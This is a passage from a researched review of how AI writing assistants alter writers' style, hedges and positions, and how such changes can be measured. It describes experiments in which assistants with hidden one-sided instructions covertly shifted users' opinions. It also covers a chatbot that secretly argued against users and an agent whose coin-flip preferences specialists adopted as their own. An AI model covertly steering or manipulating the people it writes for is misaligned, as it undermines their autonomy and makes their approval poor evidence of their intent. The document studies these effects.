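| The same rating: edited text against unaided text | +0.01 | −0.17 to 0.19 |

Editing made the drafts slightly more like the participants' own writing. On the tasks where participants thought style mattered most, similarity to their own writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is identical, and similarity to AI text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The edits moved each text closer to that participant's own writing than to other people's. Yet the participants judged the edited texts just as representative of them as those they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they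 would prefer to work this way in future.

One participant changed the start of their wedding vows from "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and replaced "quick wit" with "love", but kept most of the rest. By LUAR's measure, the edited vows were slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft was.

LUAR is an imperfect measure of a writer's style. Given one unaided text, it picked out the same person's other unaided text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Participants also wrote their unaided texts for different occasions, and someone's apology may not show how they would write a eulogy. Baumler and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated how well people captured their own style.

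The participants' ratings have weaknesses too. They were rating work they had just done, which used invented details and would never be read by a real bride or grieving family. They had also been told that a $3 bonus depended on keeping their style consistent throughout, which may have encouraged them to find it consistent. The heavy chatbot users who wrote about money and happiness did notice a loss of voice. But Baumler and colleagues had asked their participants to put their own style back in, and that work may have made the drafts feel like theirs.

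### Who is right about a voice

Baumler and colleagues suggest that the measurements and the ratings may differ because the participants missed traces of the AI's style, or because the program measured features that don't matter to them.

There is some evidence that people miss differences between AI writing and their own when they revise. Participants removed 23% of the dashes in the drafts, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions. Dashes and contractions are both widely known differences between human and AI writing. But participants seldom removed words such as "guiding" and "understanding", which the AI used far more often than they did. People can't easily notice how often they write a word like "of". If voice consists of such habits, other people or a program may be able to identify it better than the writer can.

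A program trained to tell authors apart will use any feature that distinguishes them, including the subjects a journalist covers. Its results don't show which habits a writer values and which they would happily give up. The 19 professional writers interviewed for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tied authenticity largely to the process and experience of writing. If they are right, a text could match a writer's style perfectly and still not be authentic, because someone else wrote it. In a survey for the same study, 30 keen readers couldn't tell the writers' AI-assisted passages from their unaided ones.

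Those readers were strangers, though. None of these studies asked the writers' friends and family, who know their voices best. A groom may think his revised vows sound like him when his wife would not.

A Japanese scientist who writes good English may still want it to sound native. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to guess authors' native languages, which had been estimated from names and affiliations, from the abstracts of research papers. One program recognised 72% of abstracts written by Japanese groups before 2016, but only 42% after GPT-4o had rewritten them. By a stylometric standard, the scientists had lost part of their voice, but a scientist who had asked for this would call it a success. It would be perverse for an assistant to preserve a voice the writer wants to change.

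The scientist may not have got native English, however. The rewriting also removed most of what marked authors as British, and their recognition rate fell from 56% to 11%. The program also began to mistake many more of the other groups' abstracts for Korean ones. In abstracts published since 2023, Utami and Sasano see authors of all backgrounds converging on a style that language models prefer, not on native English. European authors, for example, now use "the" and "a" less than before. Authors' styles had already begun to converge before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the only cause. The assistant should aim for what the scientist wants, but a scientist who isn't sure what native English sounds like will struggle to notice the difference, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant succeeded.

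Correcting a writer's errors can make a text less like their own writing. One of Baumler and colleagues' participants added two lines to a draft, typing "anotjer" for "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The additions raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but with the errors corrected it would have been 0.70. The missing spaces are a habit, since the participant had left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing, while "anotjer" looks like a slip. The participant could tell an assistant to fix the typo and keep the comma spacing, but might never have noticed the spacing.

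Some so-called errors are correct in the writer's variety of English. Many Indian professionals write "kindly do the needful", where "kindly" shows respect for rank. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make texts containing such Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian expressions more professional and grammatical. The models removed 37% of the regional vocabulary and 71.5% of the expressions that convey politeness or social position. Asking them to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the overall loss by 29%, but sometimes a model kept the word "kindly" without the deference. No speakers of these varieties judged the results. Their preferences might depend on the recipient, since the same person could want "do the needful" in an email to the Delhi office but not in one to a client in Ohio.

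These cases require both stylometry and the writer's judgment, because stylometry can find changes that the writer would overlook, but only the writer can say which of them matter.

### The translators' habits, marker by marker

Utami and Sasano liken AI revision to translation, which they say makes texts simpler and more standard. Van Nuenen's results support the idea that AI revision makes texts more standard, but not that it makes them simpler. The percentages below are averages across the three models for the request to improve the story.

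| Marker | Change | Nearest habit of translators | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | Normalization, ennoblement | Yes |
| Word length | +9% | Ennoblement | Yes |
| Variety of words (three markers) | Up | Replacing repeated words with synonyms | Yes, but simplification predicts the reverse |
| Commas | +67% | Changing the author's rhythm | Yes |
| Dashes | +326% | Changing the author's rhythm | Partly, as translators aren't known for adding dashes |
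| Emotion words | +14% | Ennoblement | Partly |
| Sentence length | +7% | Explicitation lengthens, simplification shortens | Unclear |
| Function words | −8% | Explicitation adds words such as "that" | No |
| Share of the 50 commonest words | −12% | Simplification relies on common words | No |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | None | No |
| Variety of letter sequences | +3% | None | No |

Gemini's rewrite of an actuary's spoken account of health insurance most closely matches what Berman calls ennoblement, where a translator makes plain wording more elegant. Kundera's French translator did this by turning a blue sky periwinkle. The actuary said that the job lets you "really develop some unique skills", and Gemini wrote of "a highly specialized and unique skill set", though the prompt asked only for a rewrite and not for improvements.

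The models' versions also show normalization. Van Nuenen used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how predictable each text was, and all three models' versions were more predictable than the originals. The new words were more expected even though they were more varied, like the synonyms Kundera disliked in translations of Kafka.

Explicitation fits worst, since translators tend to add words such as "because" and the models removed them. The evidence that the models removed them is not very strong, though. Van Nuenen counted causal words per sentence, so splitting sentences lowers the figure even if every "because" is kept, and Claude's versions had about nine more sentences than the originals. In the break-up story, GPT-5.4 even added a "because" to explain why the couple had separated.

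A model revising a text can turn "I was so sad" into "the sadness was overwhelming" and still seem to have kept the meaning. This loss of "I" has no real counterpart in translation, because a translator working sentence by sentence would usually be making a mistake by removing the narrator.

Differences between languages can't explain any of these changes, because the stories were in English both before and after revision. But van Nuenen didn't have human editors revise the same stories, so the comparison can't show whether the models ennoble more than an ordinary copy-editor would.

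## How a change of meaning can be measured

Two of the studies described so far used the same small embedding model, MiniLM, but interpreted its output in opposite ways. Van Nuenen used it to compare personal stories with their AI revisions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity to the originals was 0.90 for GPT-5.4's revisions, 0.85 for Claude's and 0.84 for Gemini's, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the style and left the content alone. Abdulhai and colleagues used MiniLM to measure how far AI revisions had moved the student essays on self-driving cars, and concluded that the models had changed the essays' meaning.

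### One model, two yardsticks

When embeddings have a length of 1, as MiniLM's normally do, the distance between two of them is the square root of 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is their similarity. Similarities of 0.90 and 0.84 therefore correspond to distances of 0.45 and 0.57. When gpt-5-mini rewrote the essays at a similar length, they moved by 0.29 on a flat map of the embeddings. Flattening can shorten distances but not lengthen them, so the essays may have moved as far as the stories did.

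Van Nuenen compared revisions with unrelated texts, but almost any recognisable version of a story will be closer to it than an unrelated text is. Abdulhai and colleagues instead used the students' own revisions, which had moved much less. Neither comparison isolates meaning, because a revision could stay very close to a story while reversing its conclusion, or move far from it through a change of style alone. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, a 2026 study of thirteen embedding models, found that embeddings pick up an author's style as well as the content, and that traces of style remain after an AI rewrite.

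### What cosine similarity measures

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies each number in *a* by the number in the same position in *b* and adds up the results. The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

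A simplified embedding of a letter might have only three numbers, one each for its topic, its wording and its position on a phone ban. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

| Letter | Topic | Wording | Position | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same wording, opposite position | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Different wording, same position | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0.80 |

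For the letter with the opposite position, the top of the formula is 36 + 4 − 1 = 39. Both lengths are √41, so the score is 39/41, or 0.95. The faithful paraphrase scores lower, at 33/41, or 0.80, because wording counts for more than position in these invented embeddings.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real embeddings mix whatever the researcher wants to measure with topic, style and length. If those other parts are much larger, they largely determine the cosine similarity. Researchers can't simply delete the topic, because ordinary training doesn't give it a separate set of numbers in the embedding.

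### A sentence and its opposite

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. A widely used embedding model gave "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity score of 0.81, but "There is no doubt that global warming is real" only 0.78. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and people use "real" and "hoax" in similar contexts.

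Extra training on negated sentences reduced the score for "hoax" to 0.39. But Truong and colleagues also trained the model to treat a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", as a match for "I will go to school". That makes sense for detecting negation, but it could make the model worse at detecting when a rewrite drops "probably".

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight scored the negation as closer to the headline than a good paraphrase, and the ninth scored them as equally close. This was an unusually bad case, since in a larger set of sentence pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the models scored the paraphrase as closer than the negation 77% of the time.

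Some software already relies on these scores. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, well above the 0.60 needed for approval. The scores were worst at detecting changes of quantity and changes from "must" to "should".

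Frias's explanation is that a reversal may need only one new word, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. So embeddings contain information about negation, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. These percentages are rough because Frias used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

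Small changes affect similarity scores even less in long passages. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98.

Similarity scores can also stay almost the same when hedges disappear. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each of 504 research papers. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the hesitant ones 13.6, yet their similarities to the originals were 0.999 and 0.998. The researchers wanted to keep the scientific content fixed and took these scores as evidence that they had. But AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions, so a difference that barely changed the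 score affected the reviewers' judgments.

Developers may also train editing systems to keep a similar score high. *RLDE* (2026) describes a system that cut documents to 55% of their length until its developers added a penalty for lost meaning. With the full set of rewards and penalties, it kept 97% of the length and, by the developers' measure, 93% of the "semantic information". The 93% figure doesn't show which information was lost. If a score hardly changes when an edit removes a "perhaps", training a system on that score will do little to protect the word.

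### Counting words and sides

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in the mix of words with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0, when two texts use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no words in common. It requires no embedding model, but it ignores word order, so "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks outweigh the benefits" have a divergence of 0.

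Suppose an assistant changes only the end of the parent's letter to the school board, from "Maybe try a ban for one term?" to "Maybe try a permanent ban?" The divergence is 0.09. Suppose instead that it keeps the proposal but rewords the letter: "I'm not totally against phones, but my son no longer chats with his mates at lunch. Perhaps trial a ban for one term?" The divergence is now 0.29, about three times as high, although this version is faithful and the first misrepresents the parent.

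A stance classifier estimates which side a text takes. The one that Tsirtsis and colleagues built also relies on embeddings, but it learns from labelled examples which differences matter on each topic, so it can usually tell the sides apart. However, researchers need labelled examples for every new topic, and the classifier puts a supporter of a one-term ban on the same side as a supporter of a permanent one. Its score is its confidence that a text is in favour, so a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 may mean that the writer's position has become clearer without becoming more extreme.

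### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers can use a program trained to recognise entailment to check whether an original text entails its revision, then swap the two texts and run it again. The revision has added something if the original doesn't entail it, and has left something out if it doesn't entail the original.

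Both directions matter, because strengthening a claim may show up in only one of them. Someone who wants phones banned permanently also wants them banned next term, so a program might mark the new letter as supporting the old proposal. The test should fail in the other direction, since a request for a one-term ban doesn't support a permanent one.

Existing programs don't apply this logic reliably. Frias tried one that ranked faithful rewrites above unfaithful ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% on a separately written set of 40, where guessing would give 50%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had more success with AlignScore, a program that rates how consistent two texts are. It gave the confident papers 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895, a much larger gap than the embeddings showed. Removing the hedges and other markers of confidence raised the lower score to 0.935, so some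 of those markers had evidently reduced it. The originals contained few hedges, though, so the confident versions had few to remove, and their high score doesn't show that AlignScore can detect a missing hedge.

### AI judges

Researchers can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same, or ask a narrower question, as Belem and colleagues did about certainty. They had gpt-5.4-mini compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory answers as ties. On 240 pairs, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The 129 people agreed with one another only weakly (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so many pairs may have no clear right answer.

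*PeerReveal* (2026) reports the most reassuring result on AI rewriting so far, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The model compared 1,810 human-written peer reviews with AI rewrites of them. It found that 99.4% of the rewrites kept the reviewer's stance, and it rated 91.2% faithful overall. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a detail, such as a citation. Whole reviews usually state their verdict plainly and give several reasons for it, so a model is less likely to mistake their stance than that of a sarcastic tweet. A judge may also rate a rewrite as faithful because it overlooked a missing "perhaps", particularly if nobody asked it to check for changes in certainty.

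A judge will also seem accurate if the texts it compares are almost identical. *perturber* (2026), a tool designed to reword text without changing its message, therefore reports both the judge's verdict and how much the wording changed. Its judge rated the meaning as unchanged in all the rewrites that changed formatting, but in only 74% of those that changed individual words.

### Going back to the author

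Abdulhai and colleagues think an assistant should produce what the writer would have written with more time and effort, so they compared its revisions with the students' own. The comparison shows how much change is normal in revision. But people also change their minds while revising. One student began wary of self-driving cars and ended up opposing them. A model that kept the first draft's position would have been faithful to the draft but further from the student's revision. Many people also ask for help because they want a letter they could not have written themselves.

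The author's verdict on whether a text keeps their meaning isn't conclusive, because it depends on what the researcher asks. After the essays on money and happiness, participants rated their satisfaction and whether the essay was in their own voice, but how well it reflected their views came up only in an open-ended question. Even a direct question won't reveal a change of meaning if the author has skimmed the text or come to agree with it while reading.

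### Which instruments would catch the permanent ban?

Here is how the instruments should perform if the assistant changes only "for one term" to "permanent", or only "Maybe try" to "I urge you to try". These are predictions based on how each instrument works, except for the divergence, which is calculated above.

| Instrument | One term becomes permanent | "Maybe" becomes "I urge you to" |
|---|---|---|
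| Cosine similarity | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Word divergence | Missed, since harmless rewording scores higher | Missed for the same reason |
| Stance classifier | Missed, since both letters favour a ban | Perhaps a small rise |
| Entailment in both directions | Caught in principle | Caught in principle |
| AI judge | Likely caught if asked what the letter proposes | Likely caught if asked how certain the parent sounds |
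| The parent's own revision | Caught if someone compares the proposals | Caught if the parent kept "maybe" |
| The parent's verdict | Caught if the parent reads closely | Caught if the parent had real doubts and notices |

The assistant's actual version of the letter changed nearly every sentence, so its cosine similarity would be lower. But a thorough, faithful rewrite would also score lower, so the lower score would be only weak evidence that the meaning had changed.

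### What a good test would need

A good test would record what the author means before the edit. For example, a parent writing a letter to ask for a ban could say how long it should last, how sure they are that it would work, and what the letter must not imply. Researchers could then check the revision against these answers, even if the first draft was vague.

The test should score claim, strength and voice separately, since in a single total a high score for voice could mask a change in meaning, such as the introduction of a permanent ban. Voice also needs its own measure. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compared several such measures on 319 posts by 30 students. An embedding trained to represent style regardless of content was better than a version of MiniLM at distinguishing pairs of posts by the same student from pairs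 by different students.

Detecting a shared drift takes many texts, but each score can be fairly rough. If a stance score is typically off by 0.2, it can't show that one letter has moved by 0.05. Averaging over 1,600 letters shrinks the random error to 0.2/√1600, or 0.005, which makes a shared drift of 0.05 easy to see. This works only if the errors average out to zero. If a classifier mistakes polite opposition for support, adding more letters will make the mistake look more certain, so people should check a sample by hand.

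An average can't replace the individual scores, because increases and decreases in certainty can cancel out. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, about 40% of the rewrites still changed it, though the increases and decreases roughly balanced.

Several recent tests meet part of this standard. Belem and colleagues' test is the strongest on certainty, with public data, human validation and separate counts of increases and decreases. However, they started from published sentences and did not ask the writers what they meant. Tsirtsis and colleagues' test measures direction across many posts, but not voice. Frias has released matched pairs, mostly short software and clinical instructions, for testing the instruments themselves.

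Röttger and colleagues came closest to recording what people meant, because they collected people's ratings and reasons before any AI wrote for them. A test of letters like the parent's would also have to record the details of the proposal, because someone who rates a school phone ban at 80 out of 100 could want it for one term or permanently.

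## Whether co-writing changes what the writer believes

A researcher who records a person's opinion before an AI edit can't assume that the opinion stays the same while the person writes. The parent who wanted a one-term phone ban might send a letter asking for a permanent one but still want only one term, so that only the text has changed. Or the parent might find the assistant's argument convincing and want a permanent ban by the time they send the letter. They might even delete everything the assistant suggested and still support a ban more strongly than before, which comparing drafts would not reveal.

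To find out whether co-writing changes what writers believe, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing and compare their answers with those of people who had no assistant.

### An assistant with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment on whether co-writing changes writers' views on public issues. In the experiment, 1,506 people in the United States replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

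The assistant had a large effect on the posts. People writing with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue in any given sentence that social media was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. Haste accounts for part of this. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

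The participants then answered a survey on whether social media was good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Researchers usually call effects of this size small.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions on average, and comparing them is still fair. But the comparison can't show which individuals changed their minds.

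A survey answer doesn't prove that someone's mind has changed, because people may want to sound consistent with what they have just written or give the researchers the result they seem to want. Trying to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation here, since only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Most didn't notice that the assistant took sides. Even among people whose own view it probably contradicted, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

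### Five more topics

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to hide the purpose of the study.

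On a five-point scale, people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The difference is about the same as if half of them had answered one step closer to "yes" than they otherwise would have, and the rest had not changed their answers.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes from this that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. But people read the list only once, before they started writing, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly, when the writer had stopped to think, and each fitted the sentence in progress. The comparison can't separate the effects of timing and repetition from the effect of writing the essay with the AI.

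In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions favoured the liberal or the conservative side depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it suggested adding that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved towards the side it favoured, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

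The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

Warnings seem to work better when people are talking to a chatbot than when they are writing with one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Disclosing that it was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning also gave some protection. Perhaps people in a conversation can see which words are the chatbot's and discount them, whereas a writer who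 has accepted a sentence regards it as their own and no longer applies the warning to it. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in their warnings, topics and models.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first of these experiments, about 30% of the people who had the autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too.

This finding rests on a weaker comparison than the main one, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who accepted none may have already liked standardized tests and had plenty to say about them, in which case they would have given favourable answers without any AI. The 2023 experiment suggests the opposite, since people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none started further from the AI's position than average, and the comparison understates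 how far they moved. Comparing their answers with opinions recorded beforehand would settle the question.

Suggestions can also influence writers who don't accept them. A writer may put the same point in their own words or spend a paragraph arguing against it. Neither a record of accepted text nor a search for copied phrases would reveal this influence.

### Why writing might change a mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three possible explanations, and said that the experiments were not designed to decide between them.

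Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A person who doubts the value of standardized tests but has just written in favour of them can relieve it by coming to view them more favourably. Williams-Ceci described this as people consciously adjusting the opinion they report, so it might change their survey answers more than their beliefs. Dissonance also requires people to notice a conflict, but most people in the experiments thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced by them.

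The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people with no firm attitude work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as they would with someone else. This doesn't require any discomfort. Someone who has never thought much about fracking might notice that their essay is mostly objections and conclude that they are against it. The inference should be weaker if they can attribute the essay to something else, such as a biased tool. The failure of the warnings therefore counts somewhat against this explanation, unless people thought the warnings didn't apply to sentences they had agreed with.

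The third explanation is biased scanning. After people spend several minutes considering arguments for one side, those arguments come to mind first when someone asks for their opinion. This best explains the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since it only requires that they read the suggestions and thought about them. It would also explain why telling people about the bias afterwards didn't help, because knowing that the suggestions were one-sided doesn't supply arguments for the other side. If this explanation is right, the shift should fade as people forget the suggestions or hear other arguments.

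Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new and convincing information from the assistant fully explained the change in people's opinions, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This isn't strong evidence, because a writer who accepts one-sided suggestions from the start will produce a post that leans from the start, regardless of when their own opinion changes. The weaker effect of the list of arguments in the later experiment is better evidence for the same conclusion.

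### Reading instead of thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions affect the writing process. They had 19 people write about social media with the same kind of one-sided assistant, then immediately showed each person a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

Suggestions tended to appear just as writers paused to work out what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one writer said. The writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about social media. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

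People often accepted a suggestion as long as they didn't disagree with it. One writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". The writer could agree with every sentence and still end up with an essay balanced differently from the one they had planned, so checking it sentence by sentence would not reveal the change.

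Many then adapted the AI's point to their own lives. One person accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then added a personal experience to explain why they had said it. Others wrote counterarguments to suggestions they had rejected, so their subject still came from the assistant. Nearly everyone felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

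Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, roughly quadrupled the odds that a person wrote about it. It also raised by 65% the odds that they wrote about it in their own words.

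The causation behind this correlation may partly run the other way. The assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would probably see more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

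### How far the experiments reach

The researchers deliberately gave all these assistants a strong bias. In 2023, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. Without an extra hidden instruction, its suggestions tended to shift to the writer's side when the writer argued strongly for the opposite view. Ordinary autocomplete may therefore reinforce a writer's existing position more often than it opposes it. But ordinary models also have leanings without being prompted to, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models edited social media posts. A company or government could also build in a bias on purpose, which a researcher quoted by Scientific American calls "a very plausible scenario".

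These experiments also tested only inline completion. They don't show whether people's opinions change when they give a chatbot a finished draft to revise.

No one measured whether the changes lasted. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, and no greater than those ordinarily caused by advertising. But people use real assistants repeatedly, and a single session can't show whether small shifts add up.

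The *Science Advances* experiments reproduced the 2023 paper's main result with new topics and newer models. But four of the five researchers on the 2023 paper also worked on the later one, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

The result closest to null comes from a task other than co-writing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect in the 2023 co-writing experiment.

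| | Co-writing experiments | Covert chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Person's task | Write a short text on the issue | Use a chatbot, with no set topic |
| When the AI argued | When the writer paused | When the policy came up |
| Side the AI took | The same side for everyone in a group | Against the person's earlier view |
| What happened to its words | The writer could adopt them | They remained the chatbot's |
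| Duration | One session | Eight weeks |
| Shift in opinion | About 0.2 standard deviations in 2023; nearly half a point out of five in 2026 | 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point |

In another group, one openly persuasive conversation did change people's views on the policy, moving attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. But a chatbot can't force its users to have such a conversation, so Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

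This criticism also partly applies to the co-writing experiments. The researchers paid people to write about assigned topics such as fracking, which most people rarely write essays about. But a parent writing to the school board about phones has chosen the topic and is looking for things to say. An assistant would have fewer chances to influence people's views this way than in the experiments, but those chances would come when people were forming or defending an opinion. An eight-week study of the letters and posts that people write anyway could show how much this matters.

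### What a writer's approval proves

When a parent approves a letter written with an assistant, their approval may be weaker evidence of what they meant than it seems. They compare the letter with what they think at that moment, so if co-writing has moved their opinion towards the text, they may approve a letter they would have rejected before they started.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all AI-assisted letters say what their writers originally meant, and that writers approve 95% of those letters and 30% of the others. An approved letter then has a 76% chance of being faithful to the writer's original intention. If co-writing changes some writers' minds, so that they approve 60% of the unfaithful letters, the chance falls to 61%. Approval would then be weaker evidence of faithfulness, even if writers are honest and read carefully.

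The shifts in the experiments were small enough that a writer's approval of a draft still has some value. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale probably wouldn't make someone who wants a one-term ban accept a permanent one, but it might keep them from noticing that a "maybe" is missing.

A note made before writing is better evidence of what someone used to think than asking them afterwards. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed about social media before they took part. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people seem to have adjusted their memory of their old opinion along with the opinion itself. Mor Naaman, who worked on both papers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

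People may also approve a text for reasons other than a change of mind. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, 669 people wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited an AI version. Some had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, both before editing and before choosing between the two versions. They edited no more than people who saw no warning, and they were just as likely to prefer the AI version. Ignorance of the risk therefore doesn't seem to explain why people approve these texts. But people can't learn from a general warning whether their own paragraph has changed, and some may knowingly accept a more extreme version because it is clearer.

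In an experiment on data analysis, specialists' sense that a recommendation was their own didn't show how much an AI agent had influenced it. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause and effect analyse data with the agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have had good reasons to follow it, since both options were defensible.

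### Finding out what you think

Someone could reply that people often don't know what they think until they have written it down. An old lady in E. M. Forster's *Aspects of the Novel* (1927) asks, "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?" On this view, the parent's original opinion has no special authority. If they began with a vague worry about phones and ended up wanting a permanent ban, they may have made progress, and an assistant that held them to that worry would do them a disservice.

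People also change their minds when they revise without a chatbot, and some suggestions contain good reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The person who accepted points about fake news and harassment knew these were real problems and may have been right to give them more weight. Another of Bhat and colleagues' participants was grateful for suggestions about misinformation and hate speech, which they wouldn't have thought of themselves. A third noticed they had moved away from their neutral position and was "fine with it".

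The experiments raise a problem for this reply. When people wrote alone about fracking or the death penalty, their opinions didn't shift in either direction on average, though some may well have changed their minds in ways that roughly cancelled out. When people wrote with an assistant, they moved towards whichever side the researchers had given it. Suppose someone concludes that social media is bad for society, but would have concluded that it is good if they had been randomly assigned the other assistant. Their essay is then poor evidence that they discovered what they really thought.

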